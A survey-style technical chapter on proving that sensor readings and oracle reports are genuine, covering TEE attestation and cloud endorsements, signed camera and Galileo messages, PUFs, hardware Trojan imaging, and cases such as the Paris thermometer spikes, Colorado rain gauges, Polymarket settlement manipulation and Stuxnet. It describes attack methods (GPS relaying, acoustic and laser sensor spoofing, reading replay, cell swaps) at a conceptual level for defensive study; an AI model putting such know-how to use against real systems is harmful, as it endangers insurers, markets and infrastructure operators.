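If physical access makes a server unsafe, the verifier needs evidence that the server is somewhere well guarded. *Proof of Cloud* gets this evidence from the cloud provider. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software the server loads and signs them. In Rezabek and colleagues' design, the provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres, and the insurer checks two signed statements, one traceable to Intel and the other to the provider.

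Two valid statements could still come from different machines. The farmer could run the virtual machine in the barn and forward every TPM request to a genuine cloud server. To tie the statements together, the virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's signing key in its TDX report, and the key works only while the cloud server is running approved software. The insurer also compares the measurements in the two statements, but matching measurements alone would not be enough, since any two servers with the same software produce the same values.

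Rezabek and colleagues prove that this defeats an attacker who controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware in the data centre and that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures. TEE.fail broke the second assumption for some Intel chips. The farmer could use a key stolen from the server in the barn to forge a report with any measurements and any TPM key, including those of a rented cloud server. To detect this, the insurer has to check whether the chip whose key signed the report belongs to the provider.

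Every TDX report comes with a certificate that contains a unique number for the processor. Google now publishes a registry of the numbers in its data centres, so a verifier can check whether a report came from one of its machines. The record for each number gives the server's region and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Flashbots, a research company that employs several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers, has added the registry to its verification software. Before the registry existed, the Ritual engineer could start Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and obtain a report that looked exactly like one from Google.

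### Endorsements from any organisation

Google's registry covers only Google, but Intel has proposed a format that any cloud provider or other owner of Intel machines can use, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets it out as a draft internet standard. An endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine identifier in the endorsement with the one in the machine's attestation.

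*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the idea to processors from other makers. An organisation verifies each of its machines, then signs a certificate that contains the chip's identifier. Later, a verifier performs ordinary attestation, takes the identifier from the verified evidence and checks that it appears in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from a chip outside the organisation doesn't help an attacker, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the identifier of the chip it came from. The insurer therefore depends only on the processors that the organisation has endorsed, rather than on every processor Intel has ever certified.

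In Sakurai's tests, the check added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of a TDX report, while a signed statement from a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds in *Proof of Cloud*. The prototype also handles SGX, AMD's SEV-SNP and a new Arm design, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version on an emulator because no hardware was available. *Proof of Cloud* has the advantage of also checking the host's software. An endorsed server could run a malicious hypervisor, which is enough for some attacks on TEEs.

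An endorsement can outlast the conditions that justified it. For example, a company may sell a server after three years to someone who puts it in a garage. Sakurai's system lets the organisation revoke the certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Intel's draft relies mainly on expiry dates, with advice to owners to keep validity periods short, but Intel's tool defaults to five years.

An attacker could also extract the key from the chip before the server reaches the organisation, or use a software attack like the one on Milan processors. Reports forged with that key would carry an identifier that the organisation has endorsed. For SGX and TDX machines, Sakurai suggests a factory reset on arrival, which replaces some of the data that an earlier attacker could abuse. TEE Anchor doesn't protect against anyone who gains physical access to the organisation's own servers.

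The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, tries to avoid relying on a single owner's claim about where a machine is. Its members send people to confirm the machine's location in person, and a majority must approve each addition to a shared list. The process is slow because somebody has to inspect every processor.

### Where the trust goes

With any of these schemes, the insurer still has to trust the chipmaker, but it trusts a named organisation instead of anyone who might have had physical access to an accepted processor. This is a large improvement, because the insurer can choose a cloud company with guards, biometric locks and a reputation to lose, and can reject processors kept in the farmer's barn. Flashbots accordingly advises its users to include the hosting provider in their trust assumptions.

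Rezabek and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a cloud provider caught attacking its own customers' servers would lose far more in future business than it could gain. This is the condition L > G from the design of oracles, with the provider's reputation in place of a deposit. That reputation is more than enough to protect an insurance policy worth 5,000 dollars. It offers much less protection if the secret is worth more than the business, if a single technician can profit without the company's knowledge, or if the provider is the party being inspected.

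A government can also compel a provider to cooperate. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, which let US authorities demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. US authorities issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The engineer also suspects, while calling this speculation, that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' secrets. If they do, a government might be able to demand those too.

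Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation until 2025, thinks it is a mistake to try to stop trusting the host altogether. In a comment the survey quotes, Glaze argues that the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. TEE.fail weakens even this more modest claim, because the provider's staff could now extract the data with equipment that costs less than the server.

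Using several providers makes the result more reliable but the data less private. Suppose three providers run the payout program independently, and each is corrupt with probability 0.01. If the insurer pays only when all three results agree, a false payment requires all three to cheat, and the chance of that is one in a million. But the farmer's log is now on three servers, so the chance that at least one provider reads it rises from 1% to about 3%.

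A processor that resists tampering by its owner would make the endorsement unnecessary. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open chip designs that outsiders can inspect. The initiative's signing chip would regenerate its key from tiny manufacturing variations, as in Rührmair's temperature-sensitive chip, and probing those variations would tend to destroy the key. The signing chip alone is a four-year project, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study. Even if the project succeeds, users will have to inspect each chip themselves or trust somebody who has.

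## Sensors that sign their readings and experiments in deceiving them

The insurer could protect more than the server by putting a chip with a signing key inside the thermometer to sign each reading immediately. Camera makers have taken this idea furthest, because people increasingly need to know whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator.

### Signing a picture inside the camera

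The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the standard attaches a manifest to each picture. This is a signed set of assertions about the picture's origin, later edits and any use of AI. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support it. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) outlines how such a system works:

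1. Before the camera takes its first picture, the manufacturer generates a pair of keys and registers the public key with a central authority.
2. For each picture, the camera computes a hash, adds assertions such as the time and the camera model, and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The viewer's software hashes the picture again, compares the result with the signed hash, and checks that the key belongs to a registered camera.

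If somebody alters the picture, the hashes no longer match. But screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, so its absence doesn't show that a picture is fake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends adding a watermark, which is more likely to survive and can lead viewers to a fuller record stored elsewhere. A forger can also replace the manifest with one that makes different assertions, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. Viewers therefore have to check whose key signed the manifest.

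According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: that viewers' software can detect tampering with the manifest, and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The paper argues that any such system should also detect changes to the rest of the file and ensure that camera and viewer agree on the time of capture. Without that agreement, the insurer could mistake a genuine photograph of the thermometer from last month's heatwave for one taken today.

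Inside the camera, anyone who controls the connection between the image sensor and the signing software can also substitute another picture. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a protected hardware path from an authenticated sensor to a secure enclave, which signs the picture and records how the camera captured it.

### Proving that an edited picture has a signed original

When a newspaper crops a photograph, its hash changes and the camera's signature no longer fits. The editing program can describe the crop in a new signed manifest, but readers then have to trust the program. Naveh and Tromer (2016), in *PhotoProof*, replaced that trust with a zero-knowledge proof. The public input x consists of the published picture, the camera's public key and a list of permitted edits. The witness w consists of the original, its signature and the edit:

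R(x, w) holds if and only if the signature on the original is valid, the edit is on the list, and applying that edit to the original gives the published picture.

The proof reveals nothing about the parts the newspaper cropped out. A second editor can make further changes and update the proof without seeing the original. Early systems could handle only small pictures, but Datta, Chen and Boneh produced such proofs for 30-megapixel pictures in *VerITAS* (2024).

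Permitted edits can still mislead. If the farmer's original shows a lighter under the thermometer, the farmer can crop out the lighter and truthfully prove that the rest comes from a signed original. The insurer learns nothing about the lighter, because the proof is designed to hide the cropped area.

### A signed photograph of a screen

*Solutions to Deepfakes* demonstrates a simpler trick, in which a C2PA camera app signed a photograph of a deepfake. The farmer could likewise edit a picture of the thermometer to show 22.3°C, display it on a monitor and photograph the monitor. Every assertion in the manifest would be correct, because the camera did take the picture at the recorded time. Sony's authentication system also records depth information, which can expose a flat screen but not a second thermometer with a false scale.

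A flaw in a Nikon camera let people get fake pictures signed without photographing a monitor. Nikon (2025) announced its authenticity service for the Z6 III on 27 August. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture from another camera that had no signing function. He then had the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, as PetaPixel reported in *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

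Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation helps only if the software that checks pictures also checks for revoked certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* column noted that other checking sites still accepted the forgeries. Horshack didn't have to extract the camera's key, because the camera signed data that had never passed through its lens. Protecting the key better would therefore not have prevented the forgery.

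### Sound, light and false echoes

An attacker can also mislead a sensor before its electronics produce any data to sign. A phone's accelerometer measures movement by how far a tiny weight on springs shifts, and sound at the right pitch can move the weight while the phone lies still. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models in *WALNUT* (2017). They could bias the readings of 75% of the models and fully control those of 65%. The bias lasted for several seconds, while full control could continue indefinitely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves*. To demonstrate full control, the team made a chart of a sensor's output spell "WALNUT". They also used a five-dollar speaker to add false steps to a Fitbit.

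Microphones can respond to light as if it were sound. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues used lasers to send silent commands to voice assistants from up to 110 metres away. They reached some devices from another building, through a window.

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the echoes. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues added false echoes to the data of a self-driving system. Their most effective method made the system detect a nonexistent obstacle in about 75% of tests. Other researchers have made real objects disappear from lidar data.

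Most of these were laboratory attacks on particular models, and attackers in the field would have to aim at a sensor that may be moving or partly covered. Adding a second sensor that works on a different physical principle would make an attack harder, because sound that moves an accelerometer's weight does nothing to a camera. A second accelerometer of the same model might fail in the same way as the first.

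### What signed navigation messages stop

A satellite-navigation receiver is easy to mislead because it only receives signals. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin broadcast false GPS signals aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The navigation equipment raised no alarm, and the crew corrected for a drift that did not exist, steering the yacht hundreds of metres off its intended course.

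Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, has offered signed messages since July 2025 through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite broadcasts data about its orbit and clock with a short authentication tag. About 30 seconds later it broadcasts the key that produced the tag, and the receiver uses that key to check the stored data. Hashing each key gives the one before it, so the receiver can trace every new key back to a root key that Galileo's operator has signed. A forger who waits for the key is too late, provided the receiver already knows the time to within a few seconds. Guessing a 40-bit tag succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

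OSNMA therefore stops an attacker from inventing orbit data, but it doesn't authenticate the moment at which a signal arrives, and the receiver calculates its position from those moments. Let x be the receiver's position, sᵢ the position of satellite i, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. Ignoring smaller errors, the receiver measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + cb

for at least four satellites, and solves for b and the three coordinates of x. Now suppose an attacker puts an antenna at another place, A, and forwards everything it picks up to the receiver with a delay τ. The measurements become

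ρᵢ = |sᵢ − A| + c(b + τ).

The relayed signals give the receiver the same measurements it would get at A with a clock error of b + τ. It therefore reports that it is at A, and every tag it checks is valid. The farmer could leave an antenna on the station's old post, move the thermometer to a warmer valley and relay the signals there.

An accurate clock can reveal the delay from relaying a signal. Over 300 metres, that delay is at least one microsecond, but a quartz clock that runs fast by one part in a million gains that much every second. Distance bounding avoids this problem because the verifier times the reply to its own unpredictable challenge.

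### Challenging the surroundings at random moments

An active sensor, such as lidar or radar, sends out a signal and measures what comes back, so it can challenge its surroundings in a similar way. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) extended PyCRA, a method they had introduced the year before. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments. If it still receives a signal once its own echoes have died away, somebody else is transmitting.

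Suppose the sensor tosses a coin before each time slot to decide whether to transmit. If an attacker must choose in advance when to send false signals, each one goes unnoticed with probability 1/2. The probability that k false signals all go unnoticed is (1/2)ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 signals.

A better attacker monitors the sensor's signal and stops transmitting whenever the sensor does. To detect this attacker, PyCRA relies on the attacker's equipment taking time to react, during which the false signal continues. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that secret test signals are useless against their strongest attackers, but they assumed that those attackers know the whole system and react without delay. Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on RFID tags.

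Other researchers later found a fundamental weakness in the method. The sensor takes readings only at intervals, so when it goes silent, a fast attacker can stop transmitting before the next reading. If the sensor takes a reading every 100 microseconds and the attacker reacts in 1 microsecond, a silence that starts at a random moment exposes the attacker only about 1% of the time. Starting each silence just before a reading helps only if the sensor's own echoes fade faster than the attacker can react. A sensor that takes readings more often costs more, and the attacker can also buy faster equipment.

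PyCRA detects false signals but not surroundings arranged to fool the sensor. A cardboard box placed on the road returns a genuine lidar echo, which stops whenever the sensor stops transmitting, so the echo passes PyCRA's check. The method also doesn't apply directly to an ordinary thermometer, which transmits no signal.

### Proofs from objects that nobody can copy

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose responses to challenges depend on random variations in its manufacture. Examples include Rührmair's temperature-sensitive chip and a transparent token full of randomly placed particles. A laser beam shone through the token produces a speckle pattern that depends on the position of every particle and on where and at what angle the beam enters.

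Rührmair's "virtual proofs of reality" extend the chip's temperature check to other physical claims, such as the distance between two tokens. The prover may open and examine the objects. The verifier first places the tokens one behind the other at each distance of interest, shines a laser through both from many random points and angles, and records the patterns in a secret list, as before but with distances instead of temperatures. A prover who later claims that the tokens are a distance D apart has to reproduce some of the patterns recorded for D.

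This can detect changes about as small as the wavelength of the laser light, but it doesn't work over metres. It also proves only the distance between these two tokens, so it can't replace position verification.

To make destruction provable, the verifier encloses one token inside another and records responses to challenges before and after adding the outer layer. The prover first answers challenges for the combined object, then melts or dissolves the outer layer and answers challenges for the inner token. Correct answers show that the prover had the intact object and then irreversibly changed it, but they don't show that anything other than this specially made object was destroyed.

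Rührmair also describes a quantum version. The verifier sends polarized photons in randomly chosen bases, and the prover stores them. Later, the verifier names a random basis for each photon, and the prover measures the photons and reports the results. The verifier checks the results for photons whose named basis matches the original, about half of them. Correct results show that the prover hadn't already measured the photons. If the prover had measured them all at the halfway angle of 22.5°, each checked result would be right with probability 0.85, and the prover would pass a test of 100 photons about once in 2,000 attempts.

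Rührmair and colleagues reported in 2015 that proof-of-concept experiments had confirmed all their optical and circuit-based versions, which cover temperature, distance and destruction. The experiments did not include the quantum version, which needs a memory that can store photons.

Extending the method to cameras is harder. A camera with p pixels and s brightness levels can record sᵖ different pictures, far too many to list. Rührmair suggests a separate proof for each pixel, but with a million pixels, 256 levels and 50 challenges per proof, a single use would still require a list of 12.8 billion entries.

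### How unclonable objects have failed

Virtual proofs assume that nobody can copy the objects, that the possible challenges are too numerous to try in advance, and that nobody can calculate the responses quickly enough to fake them. If the farmer could calculate how the chip responds at 22.3°C, a computer could answer the insurer while the chip stayed at 20.3°C.

Attackers have broken several ordinary PUFs, as Rührmair (2022) recounts in *Secret-free security*. One widely studied design, the Arbiter PUF, compares tiny delays in a chip's circuits. It doesn't store a key, but the delays have to stay secret. Some researchers worked them out by applying machine learning to a sample of responses, and others by observing the faint light that the running chip emits.

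Rührmair therefore recommends objects that would remain secure even if an attacker knew the position of every atom. One example is a token with only 25 particles. Existing microscopes can locate all of them to within a few nanometres in under a second, but nobody can place 25 particles that precisely to make a copy. But anyone who knew the layout could calculate the token's responses, so it works only when the verifier can examine it in person. Remote proofs need objects that are too complex to simulate in time. Rührmair warns that the difficulty of copying and the difficulty of simulation are both unproven assumptions, and that future attackers may overcome them.

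*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) applies the idea to the sensing material itself. It demonstrates a passive neutron sensor that does not depend on trusted electronics or conventional cryptography. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a PUF to authenticate the readings of an industrial sensor. The tests used a model water tank and a software imitation of the PUF, so the results don't show how well a real one would resist attack.

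To detect the farmer's hair dryer, the insurer would also have to monitor the sensor's surroundings. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, researchers monitored a room by placing randomly angled mirrors in it and measuring how the room and its contents scattered and absorbed radio waves. Any disturbance in the room changes the measurements. This method suits a closed storeroom much better than a weather station in a field, where grass and animals move all the time.

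### Changes made during chip manufacture

The chip that signs the temperature may differ from its design. Most companies that design chips send the layout to an outside factory, where a dishonest employee could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuits. The chip's key and certificate would still be genuine, so a signature or an attestation report would not reveal the change.

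One way to find such changes is to photograph the chip and compare it with its design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried this on four chips from successive generations of technology. One team created ten differences between each chip and its design file by adding or replacing logic cells, the small standard circuits that engineers use to build a chip. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took pictures with an electron microscope and used software to search them for differences.

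| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which has the smallest features. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the search took another two to five.

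*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a better method and found all 40 changes. But the first team had chosen its changes at random, and a skilled attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such pairs and found five in the 28-nanometre technology whose two cells their method could not tell apart. Many of the most similar pairs are a cell and its logical opposite, such as one that passes a bit on unchanged and one that flips it.

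Dorschel and colleagues needed only a few swaps in the layout of a small processor to disable the check that keeps ordinary programs away from protected data. The 28-nanometre version took two swaps and the 65-nanometre version took three. They worked with layouts and existing pictures and did not manufacture the altered processor. Electrical tests might expose such a crude change, because every program would have full access. A Trojan that waits for a particular signal would be harder to find but would need more swaps.

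Designers can avoid the cells that look alike without making the chip much larger or slower, according to Dorschel and colleagues. That would defeat attackers who only swap cells, but a fully malicious factory could also change the chemical treatment of the silicon, which ordinary pictures of this kind don't show. Rearranging the layout doesn't remove the risk either. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre technology against three attackers, and even the best-optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

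Imaging also destroys the chip. If an attacker has altered the design file, every chip from that batch contains the change, so examining one may be enough. If only one chip in a hundred is altered, the insurer would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one, and each would take more than a day of microscope time. If the farmer has swapped the chip in a single thermometer, the insurer can detect the swap by imaging that chip, but must then replace the thermometer.

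## Recorded cases of corrupted measurements and reports

In April 2026, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris twice recorded a sudden evening jump in temperature, and gamblers who had bet on unusual highs made money. The thermometer belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service, and Polymarket used the readings to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. As far as anyone knows, every step after the thermometer's reading worked as designed, so signing the readings would not have helped.

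### Two warm evenings in Paris

The temperature readings rose by about 4°C on 6 April and 5°C on 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the second day, the recorded temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a heat source near the instruments would explain both changes, while editing only the temperature figures would not explain the drop in humidity.

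One trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The odds implied a chance of about half a percent. The trader staked 20 times their usual amount and later deleted the account. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* adds that another account, less than a month old, won nearly $14,000 with a $735 bet on 6 April and a further $2,200 on a related bet.

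Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both spikes to Météo-France. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali also flagged them. His company certifies weather data for insurance policies that, like the farmer's, pay when a reading crosses a threshold, and he was watching this station because clients held such policies there. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no similar spike at any other station in the area. Météo-France inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police based on data analysis and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget.

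This evidence makes tampering very likely, but the hair dryer is only a theory from online forums, where others suggested a lighter. Hallali told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. The exact cause was still unconfirmed when CNN published Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. A winning bet also doesn't prove that the trader tampered with the sensor, because someone watching the live readings could have bought just after the spike began.

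By early December 2026, no arrest or official explanation appears to have become public. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but the order doesn't establish who heated the sensor or how. The bets still depend on one station after the move to Le Bourget, so the weakness remains. Using the median of three stations would have excluded both spikes.

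### Covered rain gauges in Colorado

The US government subsidizes crop insurance that pays when an area gets less rain than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others tampered with rain gauges in southeastern Colorado to make the area seem drier, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, announced in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. Jagers usually laid a disc blade from a plough-like implement over a gauge in Lamar.

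Both men pleaded guilty and went to prison, for two and six months respectively. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. A private person had filed a whistleblower suit in 2020, three years after the tampering ended. The whistleblower has since died, and the estate will receive about $500,000.

A covered rain gauge is harder to spot than a heated thermometer. It reads zero, as a working gauge does on any dry day, and a storm can soak one farm and miss the next, so a single dry reading beside a wet one is little evidence of tampering. An insurer would have to compare readings over many days or send somebody to look at the gauge.

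People have cheated at weather bets for much longer. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes an 1871 newspaper report of speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify temperatures. Others in St. Louis altered the reports while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to reject any report with erasures. This protected against changes made in transit, but not against tampering with the gauge or bribed officials writing false numbers.

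### A false answer and a manufactured price

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. No agreement existed, but the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. Proposing an answer had taken a bond of only $750. Somebody disputed the proposed answer, so UMA's token holders had to vote. A large holder cast many votes for "yes", and "yes" won, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*.

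Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but refused refunds. It is unclear whether the large holder had also bet on "yes", so the error is better established than the motive. Anyone who read the news could see the mistake, but that didn't change the payouts, because under the contract's rules the vote decided who got paid.

In the Mango Markets case, by contrast, the oracle's report was correct. Mango Markets was a blockchain lending and trading platform that let customers borrow against their holdings. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg inflated the price of the platform's own token, MNGO, by trading with himself. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral and borrowed about $110 million, with no intention of repaying it, according to prosecutors. The inflated price accurately reflected recent trades but was a poor estimate of what a lender could get by selling the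 collateral, because there were few other buyers at that price.

Ciliberto and colleagues would call this a failure of adequacy rather than fidelity, because the record matched the world but the parties had chosen the wrong thing to record. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025, reasoning that the platform had measured the collateral's actual value itself, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors challenged the acquittal on the wire fraud charge in December 2025. They argue that borrowing implies an intent to repay, whether software or a person approves the loan.

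### Pushing the price of Bitcoin for ten seconds

Even a market as large as Bitcoin's can be worth manipulating if a bet depends on its price at a single moment. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. A Chainlink oracle supplied both prices by combining data from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined activity on Binance, the largest of those exchanges, just before each period ended.

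After the launch, the absolute difference between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%. When the bet was still close to even, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other periods, and about a quarter of the resulting price change reversed within ten seconds. A trader acting on real news about Bitcoin would have no reason to prefer those moments, and a price change caused by news would normally last.

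Combining prices from many exchanges gave less protection than it might seem to. Honest traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly bring prices on the others into line, so pushing the price on Binance can move them all, which makes this another common-cause failure.

To estimate the profits, Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600, as manipulated. In normal periods, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning just before the end lost 1% of the time. In the manipulated periods, it lost 34% of the time when the late orders ran against it. The researchers identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

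The individual accounts are the weakest part of this evidence. Dai and colleagues picked them by their profits and could not observe their intentions, so some may have been lucky. Large late orders would also overturn some bets whatever the traders' purpose. The orders don't fit well with the obvious innocent explanation, hedging, in which a trader buys Bitcoin to offset the risk of a bet. A nearly decided bet leaves little risk to offset, and a hedger would normally trade throughout the five minutes.

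Polymarket then changed the rule so that, from 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average price over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push moves this average by only a sixth of the change in price, so shifting the average by $10 requires moving the price by $60. The unusual order flow largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the first change, on 7 August, made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts chosen for past winnings would probably have done worse anyway, so the change in order flow is better evidence than the fall in their profits.

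### Replayed readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was a malicious program aimed at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks in its code. The older one took over the industrial controllers that connect pressure sensors and valves to the plant's safety software. It let the real signals through until the attack began, then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves. The safety software kept running but received the recorded readings, so the operators' screens and automatic alarms would have shown normal pressure as the real pressure rose.

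A pressure gauge with a separate display would have shown the difference. The loop was also fairly crude. Real readings fluctuate, but a program that compared each 21 seconds of readings with the previous 21 would have found them identical. Operators could also have changed the pressure slightly at secret, random times and checked whether the readings responded.

The later attack changed the centrifuges' speed. In one version, it raised the frequency of their motors for 15 minutes from a nominal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the rotors break. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings that should have alerted the operators. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives this account, drawing on the security company Symantec's analysis of the code.

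Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010. Reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant, showed that 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section were disconnected. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls Stuxnet looked for. Faulty manufacturing could also have broken the centrifuges. Langner likewise calls Stuxnet's effect unclear.

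The plant's poor reliability made sabotage harder to recognize. Officials close to the agency estimated that up to 10% of centrifuges normally failed each year, which would be about 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak. An attack that broke a few hundred over a year could have been mistaken for normal failures.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | What somebody altered | Known outlay | Known gain or damage | What exposed it |
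|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Probably the air around a thermometer | Bets of $119 and $735 | About $37,000 for two accounts | Other stations, large winnings, inspection |
| Colorado | Rain gauges | Silicone and farm equipment | $3.1 million in restitution | At least in part, a whistleblower |
| Ukraine bet | A vote on the facts | Enough tokens to sway the vote | Unknown share of a $7 million market | Public news |
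| Mango Markets | A token's market price | Money for the trades | About $110 million | The loss itself |
| Bitcoin contracts | Bitcoin's price for a few seconds | Trading costs | $8.2 million in two months | Order flow and profits |
| Stuxnet | Sensor readings and motor speeds | Unknown | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | The program's code |

Paris is the only one of these cases in which a comparison with other instruments clearly exposed the tampering. The comparison worked because whoever heated one thermometer hadn't heated those at neighbouring stations. But it wasn't part of the contract, and outsiders made it on their own initiative. The same thermometer produced a second winning spike nine days after Infoclimat members flagged the first.

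Physical inspection gave Météo-France more than a strange graph as grounds to complain of tampering with its equipment. At Natanz, inspectors could see that centrifuges were missing but could not learn why by counting the machines. Researchers found the explanation by studying the malicious code after it had spread well beyond the plant.

Suspicious gains are useful evidence of manipulation when the measurement itself is correct. A second oracle would have reported the same inflated price for MNGO, and a second Bitcoin exchange would soon have shown much the same movement as Binance, so investigators had to find out who had traded and who had profited. This is much easier with a public blockchain than with a private insurance fund, although the blockchain lists account numbers rather than names.

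None of these methods stopped the payments in the four market cases. The Paris bets paid out, the Ukraine result stood, Eisenberg withdrew the money, and the Bitcoin contracts settled every five minutes. To avoid a false payment, an insurer has to compare stations or inspect the thermometer before it pays, and so loses some of the speed that makes automatic contracts attractive.

### Tampering that nobody notices

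A list of known cases can't show how common tampering is, because it omits tampering that nobody detected. If people detect a fraction r of all incidents and know of n, the expected total is roughly n/r, but the known cases provide no estimate of r. Six known cases could mean six incidents if people detect every one, or 600 if they detect only one in a hundred.

Known cases are also likely to be the clumsy ones. The first known version of Stuxnet reached VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, in 2007, but according to Langner, no antivirus company understood it at the time. If Stuxnet had never spread or returned in a later version, the sample might still be unexplained.

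The Paris bet was profitable because the outcome was unlikely, which also made the temperature spike conspicuous. A subtler cheat could wait for a day when the outcomes were about equally likely and raise the reading by half a degree. But if a winning contract cost 40 cents and paid $1, a profit of $21,398 would require a stake of more than $14,000, and a bet that large might attract attention instead.

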